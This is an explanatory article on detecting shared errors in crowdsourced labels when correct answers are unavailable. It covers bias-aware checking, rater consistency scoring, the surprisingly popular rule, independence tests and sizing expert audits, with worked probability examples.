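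Now suppose the label is wrong, but a shared bias makes checkers approve it 60% of the time. In 20 checks, there will be about 12 approvals and eight rejections. The rejections cancel eight of the approvals, and the remaining four raise the odds in favour of the wrong label to 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561 to 1. After 100 checks, there will be about 20 more approvals than rejections, and the requester's confidence approaches certainty as checks are added.

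The paper expresses this with a formula for the chance that a checker approves:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(±w + d))

Here w is the strength of the checker's evidence, counted as positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. The bias adds d in favour of the label. If d is greater than w, checkers approve a wrong label more than half the time, and the false confidence grows without limit.

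The paper's method avoids this by keeping two explanations in play: the label may be right, or it may be wrong and favoured by a bias. Suppose the bias is strong enough that checkers approve a wrong label 90% of the time, as often as they approve a right one without the bias. No number of checks can then separate the two explanations. If the requester starts with a 60% chance that the label is right and, independently, a 30% chance that the bias is present, the probability that the label is right settles at

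(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 78%

More approvals will not raise confidence any further. This safeguard works only if the requester already suspected a bias. If the requester gave the bias a starting probability of zero, the method would be as overconfident as the ordinary calculation.

A real dataset in the paper, containing comparisons of chatbot answers designed to mislead judges, comes close to this situation. Further judgements supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so they provided almost no information about whether it was right.

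### When a fresh label helps

Asking raters for a new label, instead of approval of the existing one, can help distinguish a correct label from one favoured by a shared bias, if the bias affects the new label differently. Suppose a new rater would agree with the existing label 90% of the time if it is right, but only 50% of the time if it is wrong and favoured by the bias. Disagreement is then five times as likely when the label is wrong (50% compared with 10%), and it lowers the probability that the label is right from 78% to 41%. Agreement raises that probability from 78% to 86%.

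If the bias affects fresh raters as strongly as it affects checkers, their labels leave the probability at 78%. A new source of labels helps only if it is less subject to the same bias. Asking a different person does not help if that person sees the same misleading form, as ImageNet's raters did.

*JABER* uses these calculations to decide whether to accept a label, check it again, request a new one, pay for a final ruling or leave the item unresolved. Its gains in simulations were modest. It reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked the label and the bias separately, and by 10.05% compared with a version that planned only one step ahead.

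In six simulated settings where errors were expensive, the new method's costs were about 3% to 11% lower than those of a method that ignores shared bias. The new method accepted a wrong label in 4% to 10% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for the other method. When errors were cheaper, the new method accepted more wrong labels than the other in four of the six settings, because further checks were not worth their cost. The test favoured the new method because the simulated answers came from its own model, with known settings.

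The researchers then tried the method on 40 factual claims, using language models as raters. The models that checked and relabelled the claims shared a background text, which could be misleading. One claim wrongly denied that *The Hobbit* was published on 21 September 1937. The background text gave the date as 22 September, so both the check and the new label supported the claim. The method estimated a 76% chance that this label was correct, but still sent the claim for a final decision to a model that searched for its own evidence, and that model corrected the label.

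It made no errors on the 40 claims, but four simpler methods didn't either, and the method that ignored bias made only one, so the test shows little about accuracy. The results also depended on the assumed costs. With lower penalties for errors and unresolved items, its total cost was 19% higher than that of the version that tracked the label and the bias separately. None of these experiments tested how well the method works with a crowd of human raters.

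### Scoring raters by their own consistency

A requester can also look for careless raters without comparing them with one another. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) showed a language model ten comments that one rater had labelled as offensive or not, and asked it to predict the rater's other labels. If the predictions had an F1 score below a chosen cut-off, they dropped the rater as inconsistent. One such rater had labelled "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive and a crude sexual joke inoffensive.

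This method can keep raters whose views are unusual but consistent. In the ten-rater example, it would keep all ten if their labels were equally predictable. The wrong label's vote share on the affected items would then stay at 66%, so the method would avoid the damage done by the agreement filter but would not correct the error.

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on two collections of online comments. With a cut-off of 0.45, it kept about 70% of raters in one collection and 55% in the other. They then separated the remaining raters into Democrats, Republicans and independents, and measured how well a language model could predict each group's combined labels. For Democrats, the F1 scores were 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.67 and 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth, an established method based on agreement.

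These scores measure how predictable the labels are, not whether they are right. Removing the people whose labels were hardest to predict should improve the scores somewhat. In the larger collection, raters labelled comments in sets of 20, so many were probably judged on only about ten predictions, and some may have failed by chance.

The method's main weakness is that it does not detect consistent bias. A rater who calls every comment in African American English offensive is easy to predict, and so is one who flags every swear word without reading the rest of the sentence. A rater who distinguishes friendly from hostile uses of the same word may be harder to predict from ten examples, and could therefore score lower despite doing the job better. Dutta and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that the method cannot reliably tell justified disagreement from inconsistency, and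 that the language model may also be biased.

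## How shared errors are detected without correct answers

Filtering raters by agreement favors those who share a common bias, and checking each rater's consistency does not remove those whose bias is steady. Both methods use only the votes, so they cannot detect an error that every rater makes.

### Why the votes are not enough

Suppose a task has two labels, yes and no, each correct for half of the items. In world B, raters are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items and wrong 90% of the time on the other quarter, which is misleading. The misleading items are a random quarter, so half are yes items and half are no items. In a world without misleading items, raters are right 90% of the time on every item.

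A given pattern of votes from n raters, k of whom answer yes, has probability u = 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ if each rater has a 90% chance of answering yes, and v = 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ if each has a 10% chance. In the better world, items whose correct answer is yes produce the pattern with probability u, and items whose correct answer is no produce it with probability v. In world B, these probabilities are swapped for a quarter of the items of each kind.

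Better world: ½u + ½v

World B: ½(¾u + ¼v) + ½(¼u + ¾v) = ½u + ½v

The totals are equal for every pattern and any number of raters. With five raters, the vote in both worlds is unanimous on 59.0% of items, four to one on 32.9% and three to two on 8.1%. A Dawid–Skene fit therefore estimates rater accuracy at 90% in both, although raters in world B are right only 70% of the time, and collecting more labels makes this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

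If the classes are not equally common, the votes still match those of more accurate raters, but on a set with a different share of yes items. If 80% of items in world B are truly yes, the votes look like those of accurate raters judging a set with 65% yes items (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%). A dataset builder who knew the true share from records would notice the mismatch, but could not learn that share from the votes.

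This result is compatible with the mathematical guarantees for the Dawid–Skene model. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that three raters who label enough of the same items usually suffice to recover everyone's error rates, though the labels may come out swapped. Raters who are right 90% of the time produce the same votes as raters who are wrong 90% of the time. Researchers rule out the swapped solution with an outside assumption. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) assumes that raters err less than half the time on average, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) suggests specifying one rater who is known to be informative. Raters in world B satisfy both assumptions because each is right 70% of the time overall, so the assumptions rule out a swap on all the items but still allow one on a quarter of them.

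Votes can still set a ceiling on accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of average agreement. The average includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large panel. Pairs of raters agree on 82% of items in both worlds, so the ceiling for a large panel is about 91%. If they agreed on only 58%, the ceiling would be about 76%. Low agreement can therefore show that labels are poor, but high agreement only raises the ceiling and does not show that the labels are good.

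### Changing the form or the item

One source of outside information is an experiment that changes something irrelevant to the correct label. Researchers have shown raters ImageNet's labels side by side, split a form for labeling tweets across two screens, told raters an author's likely dialect, displayed a model's suggestions, and made chatbot answers sound more assertive. If the labels shift, as they did with the tweet forms, at least one version must have produced wrong labels, but the shift doesn't show which one. This method also can't detect an error common to all the versions.

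Comparing totals can also miss an error that the experiment did change. Suppose a new form removes whatever misled the raters in world B. The share of yes labels stays at 50%, because the old form had turned as many yes items into no as no items into yes. Researchers would see the difference only by comparing the labels item by item. Two panels of five raters would reach different majority labels on about 26% of items if they used different forms, and on 1.7% if they used the same form. Such an experiment therefore needs a repeat panel for at least one form, to show how much of the difference is noise.

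### Comparing pools of raters

Raters with different backgrounds may not share a misconception. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) examined three datasets of comments from English Wikipedia, each with about ten raters per comment. It compared groups only on comments that both groups had labelled. The table shows how often each group said a comment contained the named problem.

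| Groups compared | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 18.7% / 16.0% | 21.4% / 17.7% | 16.4% / 12.1% |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 18.5% / 15.8% | 20.9% / 17.8% | 15.1% / 12.5% |
| Without / with a bachelor's degree | 17.6% / 15.8% | 20.3% / 17.6% | 15.2% / 12.6% |
| Native / non-native English speakers | 20.0% / 14.4% | 23.2% / 16.1% | 16.9% / 11.8% |

The gaps do not show which group is right. Native speakers may recognise insults that others miss, or they may be too strict.

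Some of the gaps may not be caused by the attribute in the first column. For example, raters without a degree flagged more comments in all three datasets, but education had no significant effect once the team's analysis also included gender, age and language.

Liu and colleagues built a model called GroupAnno, which extends the Dawid–Skene approach to groups. It describes each rater by the chance of flagging a truly toxic comment and the chance of passing a harmless one. For both, the expected value is a sum:

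rater's expected rate = overall average + effects of the rater's groups + individual deviation

The method estimates these parts and the true labels together, while training a classifier on the text. It helps most with raters who have labelled only a few comments, because it can estimate their tendencies from those of their groups. In the team's tests, it recovered true labels more accurately than competing methods.

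The method's weakness is how it decides which group is biased. Liu and colleagues had no true labels for the Wikipedia comments, so they first measured each rater's bias against the majority vote, and GroupAnno's estimates also start from the raters' votes. In the earlier example of ten raters, seven misread a dialect that the other three knew. The seven matched the majority label 90% of the time and the three 74%, so a group model would start by attributing the bias to the three accurate raters. The method also assumes conditional independence, as Dawid and Skene's model does.

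A better comparison uses a group chosen for each item. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that people targeted by a statement often disagree with most raters about whether it is offensive, and may know more about its context. Its model predicts which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. If the predicted rating differs greatly from the majority label, the item is worth checking.

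Comparing pools of raters requires datasets that keep individual labels and some record of who gave them. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured each rater's agreement with the majority across eight tasks. In most cases, the majority vote poorly represented a substantial number of raters, which the final labels alone could not have shown. Even with individual records, comparing pools cannot reveal a mistake common to every pool, or one that depends on a trait nobody recorded.

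### Asking raters to predict one another's answers

People who know that a popular belief is wrong often also know that it is popular. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge to overrule a mistaken majority. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

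Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these two percentages but are unsure which situation they are in, so their predictions of the share of yes votes fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

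Weighting votes by confidence would not achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a more detailed model in which people update their beliefs correctly after seeing their own evidence. They use it to compare Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
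| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, although the correct answers differ. Only the predictions separate them.

The rule's guarantee holds only if people have a good idea of how votes would divide under each possible truth. The correct answer must also get more votes than it would if it were false. The number of voters must be large because, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains, the proof concerns what happens as the crowd grows without limit. Most importantly, somebody must have good evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that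 fits it best may be wrong.

The rule may fail to catch a shared error if the minority doesn't expect most people to make it. Suppose 90% of raters accept the label "black-footed ferret" for a photograph of a domestic ferret. If the other 10% are specialists, they may expect 95% of people to accept it. If everyone else expects the same, the actual 90% is below the average prediction, so the rule correctly rejects the label. But suppose the 10% rejected the label by accident, and every rater expects 85% of the others to give the same answer they did. The average prediction for acceptance is then 78% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15%). The actual 90% is higher, so the rule endorses the wrong label.

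Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals.

The rule was less effective on the general-knowledge questions, which Mechanical Turk workers answered, reducing errors by 14%. For 81% of those questions, the average predicted split was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. The workers may have had little idea what others would say. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon said that if everyone guesses that others will split evenly, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer.

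Later tests on forecasts were less favourable. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to the 256 games of an American football season, using predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. They first reported 174 correct predictions. After finding a coding error, they reduced this to 170 in a corrigendum and concluded that the rule had done slightly worse than picking the most common prediction. In one game, 22% of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, while participants had expected 20% to do so. The rule therefore chose the Browns, who lost.

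Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies.

| Forecasts | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, students with high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
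| US elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections, participants with high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly fans from Reddit | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among people who had shown their knowledge in a quiz, but worse among those who claimed to be experts on politics. Most of the differences were tiny. For the students with high quiz scores, the advantage in football was 2.5 games out of 216, counting ties as half.

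These results are limited evidence about labelling, because nobody knows the winner of a future game, while a rater may know which animal is in a photograph. The dermatology test is closer to an ordinary labelling task. Small tests also often miss a real advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with 50 questions and 30 people, the rule beat majority voting by a statistically significant margin in only 40% of studies.

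The rule requires a second question for every item, which takes more of raters' time. It could be worth using on a sample of items where a dataset builder suspects a common misconception, if some raters in the pool know the correct answer.

### Looking for agreement that the true label cannot explain

If raters err independently, their accuracy determines how often each pair will agree. For a task with two labels, let pᵢ and pⱼ be the accuracies of raters i and j, and assume that each is equally accurate on both labels. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

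2 × agreement − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

The left side, written c₁₂ for raters 1 and 2, is the product of one factor from each rater, and a rater's factor is the same with every partner. For any four raters, c₁₂ × c₃₄ must therefore equal c₁₃ × c₂₄. A large mismatch means that the true label cannot explain all the agreement.

The check works well on the ten raters, seven of whom share a bias. Two raters with the bias agree on 82% of items, as do two without it, but a mixed pair agrees on only 69%. If raters 1 and 2 have the bias and raters 3 and 4 do not, c₁₂ × c₃₄ is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, while c₁₃ × c₂₄ is 0.384 × 0.384 = 0.15. The unequal products show that there are two groups, but not which group is wrong, because raters agree equally often within each group.

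In world B, the check does not detect the shared error. Every pair agrees on 82% of items, so c is 0.64 for every pair and both products are 0.41. Independent raters with 90% accuracy would produce the same figures, since (2 × 0.9 − 1)² is also 0.64. Tests of this kind detect dependence when some raters agree with each other more than the rest do, but an error that everyone shares raises agreement equally for every pair.

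Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, developed a more general version to catch people who deliberately sabotage a project. It allows any number of labels and lets each rater's accuracy vary between labels. With K labels, K² numbers per rater are enough to explain all the agreement between independent raters. The method separates raters whose agreement fits this structure from those whose agreement does not. It then combines the suspects' answers into a single vote, so that a group acting together counts only once.

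To decide which group is honest, the method needs either one trusted rater or the assumption that most raters are honest. If it separated the seven biased raters from the three accurate ones and assumed the majority was honest, it would treat the accurate raters as the saboteurs. Including one rater known to understand the dialect would avoid this.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) instead compares groups of three. Its tests are for classifiers, but the algebra applies equally to people. Three raters choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of answers. If their errors are independent, the frequencies of these patterns determine the share of items with each true label and every rater's accuracy on each label, except that the two labels may be swapped.

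Four raters can form four different trios. Each rater belongs to three of these trios and so gets three estimates of their accuracy. If a rater's three estimates differ, the raters' errors cannot all be independent. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that consistent estimates would, in turn, prove that the errors are uncorrelated in the sample.

They tried the check on three public datasets with known answers, using classifiers trained on different features to make their errors as independent as possible. On one dataset, where the errors were almost uncorrelated, the estimates differed by about one percentage point and were close to the true accuracies. On a dataset of spam emails, the estimates were good for the label with small error correlations but inconsistent for the other label, where the correlations were about 12 times as large. The team presented the runs that came closest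 to independence, so the results show that the check can work, but not how often.

World B is a counterexample to the conjecture. All four trios would estimate that half the items are in each class and that every rater is 90% accurate, even though the raters' errors are strongly correlated. Consistent estimates are therefore evidence against an error shared by only some of the raters, but not against one shared by all four.

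The paper also gives a test that needs only three raters. In a sample of 1,000 items, the true share with a given label must be a whole number of thousandths. If the formula for calculating that share from independent raters produces an irrational square root, the raters' errors are correlated. The test is almost useless in practice because real samples nearly always contain some small correlation and fail it.

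For numerical scores, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues prove that the trios can also be consistent when every pair's errors are equally correlated. They consider this an unlikely coincidence, which may be true for classifiers built in different ways, but it is much more likely for people who all use the same misleading form.

### Separating the sources of variation

Dependence tests show that some raters' answers are linked. Measurement models, like those psychologists use to analyse exams, estimate how much the items, the raters and the circumstances each contribute to the variation in labels. Chew and colleagues applied such models to the natural language inference data in which four raters labelled 500 items and later judged one another's labels and reasons.

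The results depended on how an error was defined. When an error was a departure from the consensus label, error rates varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between labelling rounds. When an error was a label that the rater later rejected, the standard deviation was 1.19 between raters and only 0.05 between items. Measured features of the text, such as sentence length and word overlap between two sentences, explained little under either definition.

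The most detailed model predicted whether one person (the judge) would approve a label and reason given by another (the labeller) or by themselves:

log-odds of approval = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

An average judge approved an average label about 90% of the time. The table shows how far approval falls when one part of the model is one standard deviation below average.

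| Part of the model | Standard deviation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 76% |
| Item | 0.97 | 78% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.48 | 86% |
| Labeller | 0.13 | 89% |

Judgements of a label therefore depended about as much on the judge as on the item, and little on who wrote the label. Some pairs of raters also approved each other's reasoning more or less often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that assuming a single true label per item fits these data poorly. The figures for judges and labellers are rough, though, because there were only four raters.

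The model has no term for the form and its instructions. If everyone uses the same form, it affects every label, and the model's constant or item terms include that effect. An item that misleads all four raters in the same way gets four matching labels, so it seems easy, and comparing the labels with the consensus cannot reveal the mistake.

Measuring the instrument's effect would require several forms, assigned at random. For tweets labelled under different versions of a form, a suitable model would be

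log-odds of "offensive" = constant + tweet + rater + form + tweet–form combination

The form part shows whether one version raises or lowers ratings in general. The combination shows whether a version affects some tweets differently from others, so it would detect the change in world B that left the totals at 50%. But both measure only differences between the versions used, so an error common to all versions would remain in the constant or the tweet part.

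### Auditing a sample with experts

The most direct source of outside information is a set of correct answers for a small random sample. The necessary number of items depends on how precise the estimate must be. If n items show an error rate of 25%, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

| Items audited | Margin around an error rate of 25% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
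| 200 | ±6.0 points |
| 289 | ±5.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points |

An audit of 289 items is therefore enough to place the error rate between 20% and 30%, whether the dataset has ten thousand items or ten million. Even a random sample of 11 items can give good evidence that the rate is below 25%, if all 11 labels are correct. At a true rate of 25%, that would happen only about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹).

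The best place to look for shared errors is among the items on which raters agreed, which an audit of only the disputed items would skip. With panels of five, about 25% of the unanimous labels in world B are wrong, compared with almost none in the better world. Checking 11 unanimous items in world B would therefore uncover at least one error 96% of the time, whereas votes alone could not distinguish the two worlds at any sample size.

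A random sample may contain too few items of the kind that misleads raters. If tweets in African American English make up 5% of a dataset, an audit of 289 tweets will include about 14. Estimating the error rate for that dialect to within five percentage points would take about 289 tweets in the dialect.

An audit can also correct a dataset's totals. Suppose raters label 30% of comments toxic, and the audit shows that they flag 90% of truly toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones. If m is the true share of toxic comments, then 0.30 = 0.20 + (0.90 − 0.20) × m, so m is about 14%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that this kind of correction does not require raters to err independently. The error rates must be the same throughout the data, though, so comments in different dialects may need separate corrections. The correction also does not identify which individual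 labels are wrong.

All these calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. If raters are wrong on 25% of items and the experts make the same mistake on half of those, the measured error rate will be 12.5%. If the experts' mistakes are instead unrelated to the raters' and fall on a random 5% of items in a task with two labels, the measured rate will be 27.5%.

Prelec and colleagues found a shared error among art professionals who estimated the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price when unsure. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every panel member. The surprisingly popular rule partly corrected the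 error by accepting a high price even when only about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.
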